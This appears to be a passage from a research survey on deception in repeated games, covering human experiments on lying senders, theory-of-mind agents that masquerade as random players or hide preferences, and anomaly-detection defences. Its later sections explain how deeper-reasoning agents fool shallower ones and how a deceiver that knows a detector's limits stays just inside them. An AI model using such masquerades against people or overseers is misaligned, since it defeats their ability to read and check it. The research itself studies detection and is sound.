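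Human senders used the deceptive tactic 28% of the time, twice the predicted 14%. Those who used it earned an average of 361 points over the first five rounds, compared with 292 for senders who first lied earlier. In the sequential equilibrium, both groups should earn the same. The model with naive players comes closer for the deceptive tactic, predicting an average of 371 if three-quarters of receivers are naive. It predicts only about 236 for a sender who lies in round one. Early liars probably earned more than predicted because receivers who had seen a lie didn't all settle on 0.5. A receiver who guesses 0 or 1 at random loses an average of 50 points in an ordinary round, twice as much as one who always chooses 0.5.

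Among receivers who had seen no lie, average distrust fell from 0.33 in round one to just over 0.285 in round five. Slightly more than half of the round-five reports these receivers got were false, so their distrust should have been about 0.5. In other rounds they were too suspicious. Even after 15 or 18 true reports in a row, when they were almost certainly facing a machine, average distrust never fell below 0.06. Their main problem was suspecting senders at the wrong time, rather than trusting them too much in general.

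Of the receivers who reached round five without seeing a lie, 57% followed the naive pattern, in which distrust never rose from one round to the next. Another 24% followed the sophisticated pattern and became more cautious in round five. On average, the cautious receivers could expect 695 points over the five rounds, compared with 615 for the naive ones. The model predicts this 80-point gap, because if half the reports in round five are false, a distrust of 0.5 earns an average of 375 points in that round and a distrust of 0.1 earns 295.

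Ettinger and Jehiel set the share of naive players in their model at three-quarters to match how often senders used the tactic. With that share, the model also predicted the proportion of cautious receivers almost exactly. A model with an adjustable share of naive players will usually fit better than one without, so the second match is better evidence than the first because the share was not chosen to produce it.

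They also ran four variants:

| Version | Deceptive tactic, sequential equilibrium | Deceptive tactic, model with naive players | Deceptive tactic, actual | Cautious receivers, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 14% | 27% | 28% | 24% |
| One sender in ten is a machine | 7.5% | 27% | 25% | 25% |
| Round five has a weight of 10 | 18% | 27% | 19% | 30% |
| Receivers know senders' payoffs | 14% | 27% | 19% | 25% |
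| Game ends after round five | 14% | 27% | 5% | 18% |

When machines were rarer, senders used the tactic almost as often as before, although the equilibrium rate falls by nearly half. This fits the model with naive players well. The result when round five carried more weight is harder to interpret. The actual rate of 19% was close to the equilibrium rate, but it was lower than in the main version, whereas the equilibrium rate is higher. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that receivers pay more attention in a more important round and so are more careful, and that senders anticipate this.

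Receivers who knew the senders' payoffs were still easy to deceive at first. In the first two games, the deceptive tactic earned senders 375 and 386 points, compared with 298 and 257 for other plans. In the last three games, it had no clear advantage. Being deceived seems to have taught receivers what to look for. In the last two games, 60% of those who had already met a sender using the tactic were cautious in round five, compared with 17% of those who hadn't. In the main version, the figures were 30% and 3%. The groups were small, but the pattern suggests that people learn more from a betrayal if they know what the other player had to gain from it.

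Neither theory explains the version that ended after round five. Senders in that version seem to have lied at random in each round, which would produce the deceptive pattern about 3% of the time. Ettinger and Jehiel think that the senders may have been too afraid to use the tactic, or that people reason differently in a simpler game.

The rules are another possible explanation. In the 20-round versions, each human sender had a fixed quota of 9, 10 or 11 false reports. Once she had used up her false or true reports, the computer made her send the other kind for the rest of the game. A sender who has to tell the truth about ten times anyway gives up little by doing so in the first four rounds. The five-round version removed both the quota and the later rounds, so it can't show which change mattered. The quota also guaranteed that people lied about half the time overall, the rate on which naive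 receivers based their beliefs. The 28% is therefore a poor guide to how often people would use the tactic if they could lie as often as they liked.

### Honesty between lasting partners

In Ettinger and Jehiel's game, an opposed sender can never gain from an honest relationship, because whatever helps the receiver hurts the sender. Wilson and Vespa (2020), in *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, studied a game in which honesty can benefit both players. They wanted to know whether the excess honesty in one-shot experiments, such as Cai and Wang's, persists when people keep the same partner.

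The game is easiest to picture as investment advice, although the instructions used neutral labels. An investment is good or bad with equal probability. An adviser sees which it is and recommends investing or staying out. The investor then invests fully, partially or not at all. According to the *Online Appendix to Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future* (Wilson and Vespa, 2019), the payoffs were as follows:

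| Investor's choice | Adviser earns | Investor earns if the investment is good | Investor earns if it is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | $3 | $3 | $0 |
| Partial | $1 | $2 | $2 |
| None | $0 | $0 | $3 |

In a one-shot game, a selfish adviser would always recommend investing if the investor believed the advice. The investor therefore ignores it and invests partially, which gives the adviser $1 and the investor $2. Both would do better if the adviser were honest and the investor followed the advice, since the adviser would then average $1.50 and the investor $3.

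In the repeated game, each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another with the same partner, so an average of three more rounds remained. Suppose the investor follows honest advice but responds to a lie by investing partially from then on. If the investment is bad, an adviser who lies earns $3 now and about $1 in each later round, or $6 in total. An honest adviser earns nothing now and an average of $1.50 in each later round, or $4.50 in total, so the threat of partial investment is too weak to keep a selfish adviser honest.

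Honesty becomes worthwhile for the adviser if the investor also pays for bad news, a payment Wilson and Vespa call an "information rent". When the adviser warns that an investment is bad, the investor invests partially instead of staying out, so the adviser still earns $1. An honest adviser then averages $2 a round in future, and a truthful warning is worth 1 + 3 × 2 = $7, more than the $6 from lying. The investor averages $2.50 a round, which is still better than ignoring the advice.

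Few pairs found this arrangement on their own. In the last eight games, which averaged several rounds each, advisers with a fixed partner honestly warned about only 26% of bad investments. In a version where pairs could chat before each of these games, advisers warned about 80%. About three-quarters of the chats mentioned the information rent. One investor wrote, "I'll click middle when it's right if you tell the truth", where "middle" was partial investment and "right" meant a bad investment. Hardly any pairs discussed what would happen if somebody broke the agreement.

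Investors can tell an honest adviser from a dishonest one only when the investment is bad, because both would recommend a good one. Wilson and Vespa tested whether this difficulty explained the lack of honesty without chat. In another version of the game, the adviser chose in advance what to say in each case, and the investor saw both choices after the round. Investors could then identify an honest adviser after a single round, but honest warnings rose only to 32%, and the rise may be due to chance. Better evidence of honesty made little difference because the pairs still hadn't agreed how to share what honesty would earn them.

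Advisers who kept the same investor were about 20 percentage points less likely to lie about a bad investment if that investor had acted in line with the information-rent arrangement in the previous round. Advisers who met a new investor every round showed no such effect.

Wilson and Vespa conclude that behaviour in their repeated game was closer to the equilibrium in which messages carry no information than to the excess honesty of one-shot experiments. Advisers who changed partners every round lied slightly more often than those in fixed pairs, though the difference may be chance, so the result does not show that a lasting relationship made people less honest. The low level of honesty may come more from this game's payoffs, or from how much practice the players had, than from repetition.

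### Starting small

The experimenters in both studies fixed the stakes. If players can set the stakes themselves, they may start with minor matters and leave important ones until they have some evidence about their partner. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) shows when this is best for both players. In its model, the sender's interests are known and the receiver's are hidden. For example, a manufacturer knows the state of demand and recommends a price to a retailer, who may prefer a higher one.

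The state is 0 or 1, and the manufacturer wants the retailer's decision to match it. An unbiased retailer wants the same. A biased retailer wants the decision to be higher than the state by b, and its loss is the squared distance between the decision and that ideal, multiplied by the stakes. Both players see the outcome of each round. If the retailer ever takes the biased decision, the manufacturer learns its type and, if b is greater than 1/2, stops giving useful advice. A biased retailer may therefore pretend to be unbiased to keep receiving accurate information.

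It is possible to work out how fast the stakes must rise from the cost of one more round of masquerade. If the retailer takes the unbiased decision now, it loses b² times the current stakes. In return, it gets accurate information in the next round. Without that information it would have to guess, and its decision would be 1/2 away from its ideal, at a cost of 1/4 times the next round's stakes. The two are equal when

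next stakes ÷ current stakes = 4b²

With b = 1, each round must matter four times as much as the one before, so the rounds of a three-round relationship would carry about 5%, 19% and 76% of the total stakes. Atakan and colleagues show that the stakes start smaller and grow faster when the potential conflict is greater.

At these stakes, a biased retailer is equally happy to keep posing as unbiased or to reveal its bias, and in equilibrium it reveals its bias with some probability in each round. A retailer that keeps taking the unbiased decision therefore gradually earns a better reputation. If biased retailers revealed themselves too often in the early rounds, the manufacturer would have no reason to give honest advice then, and if they did so too rarely, too many would remain later. The manufacturer doesn't want to expose them all at once, because it prefers dealing with a biased retailer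 to having no useful communication.

Starting with small stakes makes cooperation possible in the earlier rounds. In the last round, when the stakes are highest, a biased retailer takes the decision it prefers. With b = 1, the manufacturer will still give honest advice in that round if the chance that the retailer is biased is no more than one half, so a biased retailer can exploit the manufacturer's trust.

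## How does a theory-of-mind agent read its partner, and how is it fooled?

In an equilibrium model, the manufacturer already knows how each type of retailer will behave. A theory-of-mind agent has to predict its partner's behaviour by putting itself in the partner's place. It can do this only for partners that reason less deeply than it does, and a deeper reasoner can exploit that limit.

### Updating, simulating and planning

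A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard model of an agent that can't see everything that matters to it. For example, a robot that doesn't know which room it is in keeps a probability for each room, updates these after every sensor reading and picks the action with the best expected results over time. The interactive version (IPOMDP) by Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi adds other agents' minds to what the agent is uncertain about. The agent can learn about another agent's beliefs only by watching what it does, and can influence them only by choosing what it sees.

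Suppose that Ann, a DoM(1) agent, plays repeatedly with Bob. After each round she updates her probabilities for his possible types:

bₜ₊₁(θ′) ∝ Σ_θ P(y | θ, x) × P(θ′ | θ, x) × bₜ(θ)

Here bₜ(θ) is the probability Ann gave to type θ before the round, x is her action and y is Bob's. P(y | θ, x) is the chance that a Bob of type θ would do what he did. P(θ′ | θ, x) is the chance that Ann's action turns a Bob of type θ into one of type θ′. Her action can change only his beliefs, since his goals stay fixed. The sum covers every type he might have been before. For a DoM(0) agent, P(θ′ | θ, x) drops out because the partner it imagines has no beliefs about it, leaving ordinary Bayes' rule.

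Next, Ann predicts how Bob would respond to each action she could take. For each type he might be, she solves his decision problem using his goals and his current opinion of her. She then averages the answers, weighted by the probability she gives each type, to get P(y | x, bₜ), her overall forecast of his reply.

Finally, she uses these forecasts to value a plan over the remaining rounds:

V(bₜ) = Σₓ π(x) × Σ_y P(y | x, bₜ) × [u(x, y) + δ × V(bₜ₊₁)]

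The plan assigns probability π(x) to action x. Her payoff this round is u(x, y), and δ is the discount factor. V(bₜ₊₁) is the value of continuing to play with the beliefs she will hold after seeing his reply. V is zero after the last round.

Ann's action affects this value now, through u, and later, by changing what Bob believes about her and therefore what he does. The equation has no separate term for honesty or deceit. The later effect is a reason to show Bob what she knows if their interests coincide, and can be a reason to mislead him if they conflict.

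The number of calculations grows quickly because Bob's decision problem contains his simulation of Ann. Alon and colleagues (2023) put the number of planning problems for a level-k agent at Mᵏ, where M is the number of possible models of an agent. With ten models, a level-3 agent must solve a thousand problems.

Some evidence suggests that people reason in a related way. *Computational Phenotyping of Two-Person Interactions Reveals Differential Neural Response to Depth-of-Thought* (2012) fitted a theory-of-mind model to 195 people playing the investor in a ten-round trust game. In each round, the investor decides how much money to give a partner, who may return some of it. The model gave the investors' choices a typical probability of about 30%, compared with 20% for guessing among the five options. A simple learning model did no better than guessing. The researchers fitted and tested the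 theory-of-mind model on the same choices, which makes it look somewhat better than it would on new data.

### Testing a sender with rejections

The 2026 simulations by Alon and colleagues use a 12-round ultimatum game. In each round, the sender gets 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money that way. If it refuses, both get nothing.

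A DoM(0) receiver assumes that the sender is one of three DoM(−1) types. A random sender picks each of the 11 possible offers with equal probability and ignores the replies. The other two types try to keep as much as they can, and each has a threshold, the least it will keep, of 0.1 or 0.5. These threshold senders react only to the last reply. They offer more after a rejection, and after an acceptance they never again offer more than the accepted amount.

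The receiver can usually tell which kind of sender it has met from the opening offer, because threshold senders open at or near 0. If the sender is random, the receiver should accept every offer, since rejecting one loses money and doesn't affect later offers. A threshold sender raises its offers when they are rejected. If they rise from 0 by 0.1 a round, a receiver that holds out for 0.5 gets nothing for five rounds and 0.5 in each of the other seven, for a total of 3.5. One that settles for 0.1 in round two gets only 1.1.

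Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, simulated this game with receivers that also had thresholds. A receiver with a threshold of 0 held out until the offer reached 0.5, while one with a threshold of 0.35 held out for more. Against a truly random sender, the DoM(0) receiver needed two rounds on average to identify the sender's type correctly.

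Alon and colleagues (2026) also count these strategic rejections as deception because, they say, the rejections plant false beliefs in the sender. The false belief is hard to identify, since a DoM(−1) sender has no model of the receiver, only a range of offers it still considers worth making. The rejections look more like bargaining with a machine that responds to pressure.

### Posing as a random sender

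A DoM(1) sender can simulate the receiver's reasoning before it makes an offer, and it does best by appearing random. A receiver that believes the sender is random will accept low offers, while one that suspects the sender has a threshold will keep rejecting them.

The sender can't check every possible game one by one. With 11 offers and two replies, each round can go 22 ways, so 12 rounds can go about 13 quadrillion ways. The sender instead plans with a sampling algorithm based on the one in Hula, Montague and Dayan's *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange* (2015), a study of repeated trust games.

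In the 2024 simulations by Alon and colleagues, the DoM(1) sender's plan was a masquerade. It opened with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, then dropped to the lowest offer the receiver would accept and stayed there. It learned that threshold from the receiver's replies.

If the deceptive sender opens with 0.3 and then offers 0.1 eleven times, and the receiver accepts every offer, the sender keeps 10.6 of the 12 units and the receiver gets 1.4. A threshold sender facing a receiver that holds out for 0.5 keeps only 3.5. Opening with 0.3 instead of 0.1 reduces the deceiver's total by 0.2.

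In the 2026 simulations, the receiver believed throughout the game that the sender was most likely random. Alon and colleagues report that a deceptive sender with a threshold of 0.1 kept on average 40% more than the receiver expected, and one with a threshold of 0.5 kept 70% more. Since a random sender keeps half the money on average, the deceptive senders kept roughly 0.70 and 0.85 of each unit. The receiver could see that it was earning less than expected, but it had no rule for treating the shortfall as a warning.

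### Why the low offers don't give the sender away

A random sender makes any particular offer with a probability of 1/11, or about 9%, whether the offer is generous or mean. A threshold sender's behaviour is much more predictable. In the 2024 simulations, Alon and colleagues used a setting equivalent to λ = 100 in the earlier formula for how closely choices follow expected utility. At that setting, each extra 0.1 makes an opening offer about 22,000 times less likely to come from a threshold sender. The receiver starts with a probability of one-third for each type, so it would reason as follows:

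| Opening offer | Chance from a random sender | Chance from a threshold sender | Belief in "random" afterwards | Later low offers after which "random" stays above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 99.995% | 4% | None |
| 0.1 | 9% | 1 in 22,000 | 99.9% | 2 |
| 0.2 | 9% | 1 in 485 million | Over 99.99% | 7 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 1 in 11 trillion | Over 99.99% | 11 |

The last column assumes the worst case for the deceiver, in which every later offer is exactly what a threshold sender would have made. A threshold sender makes such an offer with a probability of nearly 1 and a random sender with a probability of 1/11, so each one cuts the odds that the sender is random by a factor of 11, the most any single offer can. An opening offer of 0.3 raises those odds by a factor of almost a trillion, while eleven low offers together can cut them by a factor of at most 11¹¹, or about 285 billion. At the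 end of the game, the receiver would still put the probability of a random sender at 63%.

The worst case need not occur. A threshold sender whose offers keep being accepted would try to lower them to 0, so a steady offer of 0.1 may not be evidence against "random" at all. This would explain why an opening offer of only 0.1 can be enough.

A person watching this game would probably become suspicious much sooner. A random sender would make eleven offers of 0.1 or less in a row only about once in 140 million games. But a random sender is equally likely to produce any exact sequence of eleven offers, and the receiver considers only the exact sequence. It uses Bayes' rule to find which of its three explanations fits best, but these don't include the true one, that the sender is thinking about the receiver's beliefs. Without a separate check for anomalies, the receiver can't detect that all three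 fit badly.

The masquerade also depends on how predictable threshold senders are. At λ = 10, a threshold sender would open with 0 only 63% of the time. An opening offer of 0.5 would then raise the belief in "random" to 91%, but three accepted offers of 0.1 would bring it down to 32%. The 2026 paper by Alon and colleagues gives a setting equivalent to λ = 10 for the receiver's choices. Since the receiver in that paper kept believing in a random sender for all 12 rounds, the threshold senders were probably more predictable than they would be at λ = 10.

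In 2024, Alon and colleagues also ran the game with even more noise, at a setting equivalent to λ = 1. At this setting, a threshold sender opens with 0 about 14% of the time, not much more often than a random sender. The DoM(0) receiver could then barely identify even the simple senders. The DoM(1) sender still fooled it, but left it less certain.

### Hiding and faking preferences

In the ultimatum game, the deceiver pretends to have no goals. In the 2023 fruit-seller simulations by Alon and colleagues, the buyer hides or misrepresents its goals when it walks to its first fruit. The buyer's values for the apple and the orange add up to 10. The two walking distances also add up to 10, as do the two prices the seller later sets. The buyer earns the value of each fruit minus the distance it walked or the price it paid, and the seller earns the price of the fruit it sells.

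Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange is 9 steps away, and the buyer values the apple at 0 and the orange at 10. A naive DoM(−1) buyer treats the two stages separately, so it walks to the orange and earns 1. A DoM(0) seller concludes that an orange must be worth at least 9 to this buyer and charges about 9, so the buyer earns only 1 more.

A DoM(1) buyer foresees this and takes the apple, which loses it 1 point. But nearly every naive buyer would have taken such a close apple, so the seller learns very little from the choice. If we ignore random errors, the seller's pricing rule gives a price of 5 for each fruit. The buyer then buys its orange for 5 and ends with 4 points instead of 2.

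This choice hides the buyer's preference more than it fakes another one, since the seller's probability that the buyer prefers apples rises only from 50% to 56%. The buyer can mislead the seller more when the preferred fruit is some distance away. If the apple is 7 steps away, a naive buyer walks to it whenever he values it above 7. The DoM(1) buyer becomes more likely than not to do so only when he values it at about 7.5 or more. If he values the apple at 7.2 and takes the nearer orange, the seller believes with about 71% probability that he prefers oranges, although he prefers apples.

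A DoM(2) seller expects these tricks. When the apple is 1 step away and the buyer takes it, the seller ignores the choice and prices both fruits equally. As the near fruit gets farther away, faking interest in it requires a longer walk, so the seller gives the choice more weight, though still less than a trusting seller would. If the buyer walks to the more distant fruit, the seller treats that as strong evidence of a real preference. A DoM(3) buyer can therefore deceive this seller only a little, mostly when the two fruits are about equally far away.

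Alon and colleagues use information theory to measure these effects in bits. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers.

Mutual information measures how much the buyer's choice reveals about its preferences on average:

I(r; a) = Σ P(r, a) × log₂[P(a | r) ÷ P(a)]

Here r is the buyer's preferences, a is the fruit it takes first, and the sum covers all combinations of the two. When the apple is 1 step away and there are no random errors, a naive buyer takes the apple nine times in ten, and its choice gives 0.47 bits of information about its preferences. A DoM(1) buyer takes the apple whatever it prefers, so its choice gives no information.

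To measure trust, the study uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the seller's beliefs before and after the choice:

D(after ‖ before) = Σ P(r | a) × log₂[P(r | a) ÷ P(r)]

A DoM(0) seller that sees the buyer walk 9 steps for an orange changes its beliefs by 3.3 bits. If the buyer takes the nearby apple, they change by only 0.15 bits. A DoM(2) seller disregards the choice, so its beliefs do not change.

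The same divergence, measured between the buyer's actual behaviour and the behaviour the seller assumes, shows how wrong the seller's model is. It was large when a DoM(1) buyer faced a DoM(0) seller, and much smaller when a DoM(3) buyer faced a DoM(2) seller. A buyer can score well on the first measure by revealing nothing, but this measure also captures behaviour that misleads the seller.

Each agent tried only to earn as much as possible, not to improve any of these scores. The concealment and scepticism followed from conflicting interests combined with a model of the other agent. These results, like those from the ultimatum game, come from simulations, so they don't show how closely people resemble such agents.

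### What a one-shot game removes

If the ultimatum game has only one round, V(bₜ₊₁) is zero and only the immediate payoff counts. A receiver that cares only about money and has a threshold of 0 accepts 0.1 from any sender, because a rejection can't lead to a better offer. The receiver may still infer from the offer what kind of sender it faces, but this doesn't change what it should do. The sender has no reason to disguise itself, because offering 0.3 instead of 0.1 would cost it 0.2 that it couldn't recover in a later round.

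The one-shot game therefore removes the masquerade but doesn't protect the receiver. Twelve one-shot games at 0.1 each would give it 1.2 units, slightly less than the 1.4 it gets from the deceiver in the repeated example. Repetition gives the receiver bargaining power, because rejecting offers now can earn it better ones later, and the masquerade works by convincing the receiver that it has no such power.

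Alon and colleagues call the fruit task "single-shot" because the buyer and seller meet only once. But the buyer's first choice affects the price it pays later, so a deception that loses points at first can still benefit the buyer overall. If the task ended after the first choice, the buyer in the example would take the orange and earn 1 point rather than lose 1 on the apple. A single meeting with linked stages can therefore reward the same kind of deception as a repeated game.

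In a game with no later stage, a deception has to benefit the deceiver immediately. False messages can do this, as inflated reports did in the marble game whenever the receiver accepted them.

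## Can an agent detect a deception it cannot model?

The receiver in the ultimatum game misread the deceptive sender because none of its three hypotheses was true. An agent with mentalising depth k imagines partners of depth k − 1, so its hypotheses don't include a deceiver of depth k + 1. It can't simply add the missing hypothesis, because a full model of such a partner would contain a model of the agent itself, including its current reasoning.

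Further updating doesn't help either, because Bayes' rule only divides belief among the hypotheses an agent already has. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019) point out in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* that this shows which type is most likely, but not whether any of them is correct. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) describes a theorem by Kalai and Lehrer that players' predictions eventually come very close to the truth if they give some probability to everything that can really happen. The receiver meets this condition trivially, because a random sender could make any series of 12 offers, but for the same reason no series can refute the random hypothesis.

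*Epistemic Traps* (2026) analyses a similar failure in an agent deciding whether to deceive. If every probability of being caught that the agent considers possible is too low to make honesty worthwhile, it keeps deceiving no matter what it observes.

In the 2026 article that describes the masquerade, Alon and colleagues propose a partial remedy called ℵ-IPOMDP. Their agent still uses Bayes' rule, but it also checks whether each hypothesis about its partner fits what it has seen. If none does, it concludes that it can't model the partner and, without working out what the partner is planning, switches to a defensive policy that doesn't depend on its beliefs.

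### Testing each hypothesis

After every round, the agent runs two tests on each type of partner it can imagine. The first looks at the partner's actions. In the simplest version, a history passes for type θ if, for every action a,

|F(a) − P_θ(a)| ≤ δ × P_θ(a)

F(a) is the share of rounds in which the partner chose a, P_θ(a) is the probability that type θ would choose it, and δ sets the tolerance. This version suits long histories and partners who behave the same way in every round. It is useless for 12 ultimatum offers. A random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers with probability 9%, but in 12 rounds at least one offer must occur at least twice, which is at least 17% of the rounds. Every possible history therefore fails the test for a random sender unless δ is at least 0.83.

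For the ultimatum game, Alon and colleagues use file compression instead. The program gzip shortens a file by replacing repeated passages with references to earlier ones, so a repetitive series of offers shrinks more than a varied one. The agent simulates 200 series of offers from type θ and compresses each of them. It then compresses the real series, and θ passes if

q(δ) ≤ c ≤ q(1 − δ)

Here c is the compression ratio of the real series, and q(δ) is the value below which a share δ of the simulated ratios fall. With δ = 0.1, c must lie in the middle 80% of the simulated ratios, and with δ = 0.3, in the middle 40%. A larger δ makes this test stricter but the frequency test more lenient.

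The second test uses the agent's own rewards. The agent simulates 200 games against type θ and totals its rewards in each. Its real total must lie between the percentiles ω and 1 − ω of these simulated totals. A deceiver can vary its offers with little loss of reward, but in this game it can't take more without lowering the receiver's total, unless it also provokes fewer rejections.

A type that fails either test once stays excluded for the rest of the game, because Alon and colleagues assume that partners don't change type. When the agent has excluded every type, it raises the alarm.

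### Plausible offers, implausible total

Suppose again that the deceptive sender opens with 0.3 and then offers 0.1 in every round. No single offer is suspicious, but if the receiver accepts them all, its total soon is:

| Round | Offer | Receiver's total | Chance of a total this low from a random sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 36% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.4% |
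| 5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5% |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2% |

In round three, for example, a random sender could have made 1,331 different series of offers, and only 56 of them add up to 0.5 or less. With ω = 0.1, the receiver therefore excludes the random sender in that round. It has probably excluded the threshold senders as well, because they usually open with an offer close to 0 and are very unlikely to open with 0.3. If so, no hypothesis is left and the receiver raises the alarm.

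Bayes' rule did not reveal this because it uses only the exact series. The reward test groups series by their total reward, and very few have a total as low as this one.

### Making deception expensive

After an alarm in a game where both players can gain, the agent follows a grim trigger, like Ann's rule of defecting for ever after one defection. In the ultimatum game, it rejects every later offer, so both players get nothing.

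In the example, an alarm in round three leaves nine rounds. The sender would have kept 0.9 units in each, so it loses 8.1 units, while the receiver loses only 0.9 in total. The more the sender keeps for itself, the less the receiver gives up by ending the deception.

The threat is credible because the receiver rejects automatically, and the deceiver reasons deeply enough to simulate this in advance. Its best plan is therefore no longer to drop to 0.1 and stay there. It must keep the receiver's total inside the limits, at least until the last round, when it can offer nothing because no rounds remain in which to punish it. The following table shows roughly what the reward test alone would require at three settings, if the receiver accepts every offer:

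| ω | Random senders outside the limits at any one check | Round in which the sender in the example stops passing as random | Least a deceiver must give in the first 11 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 5 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 3 | 4.1 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 2 | 4.9 |

Without the tests, the sender in the example gives away only 1.3 units in those 11 rounds. At ω = 0.3, it would have to offer about 0.45 a round. A sender with a threshold of 0.1 still gains, but one with a threshold of 0.5 counts only what it keeps beyond half as a gain, which is about 0.05 a round. The compression test limits both senders further because it also makes them vary their offers.

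*Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) reports a similar deterrent from a competition between agents in economic games. When buyers kept track of a seller's past claims and discovered one bluff, they bought less for the rest of the game, and the seller lost more than the bluff had earned. But catching a bluff is easier than noticing that a series of offers has an unusual total.

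### Fairer, but not clearly richer

In the simulations by Alon and colleagues, both deceptive senders still posed as random but made more varied and more generous offers. With δ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The senders eventually failed the reward test anyway. With both parameters at 0.3, the sender with the lower threshold failed the compression test after six rounds, which set off the alarm.

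It is less clear that the receiver earned more. Alon and colleagues compare its average reward with a "sucker payoff" of 0.1 a round. Against the low-threshold sender, the receiver earned more than this at most settings, and twice as much at the best one. Against the high-threshold sender, it beat the sucker payoff only at the most lenient setting, with both parameters at 0.1. At other settings the alarm came so early that both players earned very little.

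But 0.1 may be too low a baseline. The figures in the same article suggest that the low-threshold sender kept about 0.70 of each unit in the game without the tests. If so, the unprotected receiver got about 0.30, and a payoff of 0.2 would be a loss. Alon and colleagues also write that some settings left the receiver's reward about the same as in the unprotected game, while others more than halved it. In an earlier version of the work, *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) call the outcome more equitable "if potentially less lucrative", which seems the fairest reading of the results.

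### When defence costs nothing

Rejecting offers in the ultimatum game destroys money. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the agent can protect itself more cheaply. Alon and colleagues tested this in a 12-round game between a row player and a column player. One of two payoff tables applies throughout, and in the cases below only the row player knows which. The numbers are what the row player wins from the column player:

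| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The players see each other's moves but learn their payoffs only at the end. A simple DoM(−1) row player expects the columns to be equally likely. In table 1 it plays top, because top would average 2 points and bottom only 0.67. In table 2 it plays bottom. A DoM(0) column player can therefore infer the table from the row player's move and choose the column where it loses nothing.

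A DoM(1) row player exploits this. When table 1 applies, it first plays bottom. The column player then concludes that table 2 applies, chooses left, and loses 4 points to the deceiver. On average, the deceiver earned 7 points more per round than the column player.

A DoM(2) column player expects the deception, so it recognises table 1 and chooses right. The deceiver then loses 2 points each round it plays the bottom row. It has no model of a partner who detects the deception, so it attributes these moves to random error and continues.

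With the ℵ mechanism, the DoM(1) row player notices that its partner keeps choosing right, when it expected left nearly every time. The row player can't check its rewards, which are hidden, but comparing move frequencies works well here because it expects almost no variation. Once it detects the mismatch, it switches to a minimax policy and picks the row with the best worst case. In table 1 that is top, where it can't lose, and the column player's best reply is middle. Both then get 0, which leaves the row player 2 points a round better off.

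In this case the mechanism protects a would-be deceiver from a better one by making honest play the safest option. A column player would have no such safe option, because each column loses at least 2 points in one of the tables.

### False alarms

An agent can infer from an alarm only that its hypotheses fit badly. Alon and colleagues assume that the agent can be wrong only about its partner's depth, but outside a simulation the hypotheses could fit badly for many other reasons.

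Even a correct hypothesis often fails these tests. At ω = 0.3, a random sender has a 60% chance of being outside the reward limits at any one check. The agent checks after every round and never readmits a rejected type, so the chance of a false alarm grows during the game. In the simulations, this chance stayed below 50% when both parameters were 0.1 and rose to almost 100% at the strictest settings.

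Punishing a random sender achieves nothing, because the sender has no deception to give up. Even at lenient settings, the receiver's average reward from such a sender fell from 0.5 to about 0.4 a round. On the more favourable reading of the results, the tests gain the receiver 0.1 a round against a deceiver. They would then avoid a net loss only if the receiver met deceivers at least as often as random senders.

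A wrong prior can look just like deception to the receiver. A sender that picks its offers at random, but only from 0 to 0.5, would give about 2.75 units in 11 rounds, which is less than the minimum at any of the three settings of ω. The receiver would raise the alarm and then turn down offers averaging 0.25 a round, even though the sender has no hidden plan.

Shallower partners can also cause false alarms. A DoM(1) agent models only DoM(0) partners, so it may treat a DoM(−1) partner as an anomaly although it could easily model one. Alon and colleagues suggest that agents include all lower levels in their models of possible partners. Unexpected generosity also sets off the alarm because the reward test has an upper limit. An agent could drop that limit, but it might then miss a deceiver that is generous at first to betray its partner later.

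Alon and colleagues also suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a measure of how well each hypothesis fits, so that the agent can respond less harshly to weaker evidence. If the players can talk, a warning might be enough. A third option is for the agent to respond to an alarm by reasoning more deeply instead of punishing. Alon's *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* describes current work on agents that adjust their depth of reasoning to the partner and the situation.

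### Deceivers who know the test

A deceiver that can simulate the receiver also knows where the limits are and can take as much as they allow. The tests therefore reduce its gain without making it honest. Stricter limits reduce the gain further but cause more false alarms.

Whether an agent detects a deception also depends on which statistic it tracks. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies opponents who assume that the next move will follow the frequencies of past moves. In one of its games, the opponent tries to match the deceiver's choice of a or b. The opponent wins a point from the deceiver if it succeeds, loses one if it fails, and can sit out a round for a tiny payment. If the deceiver alternates b, a, b, a, the opponent keeps guessing whichever move has been more common, which is the wrong one. Over 20 rounds the deceiver wins 11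 points, whereas choosing at random with announced odds of 50:50 would earn it nothing on average.

The alternating deceiver also plays each action half the time, so a frequency test for a 50:50 player would not detect it in the long run. A test that takes account of order, as compression does, should detect the pattern. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy found the same weakness when testing hypotheses about simulated agents over 10,000 steps. Their method compares scores for the agent's real actions with scores for actions sampled from the hypothesis, and rejects the hypothesis if a difference as large as the one observed would be very unlikely by chance (a p-value below 0.01). With random behaviours, most scoring rules led to the right decision nearly all the time. But a score based only on overall frequencies usually failed to reject wrong hypotheses, because the behaviours all used each action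 about equally often in the long run.

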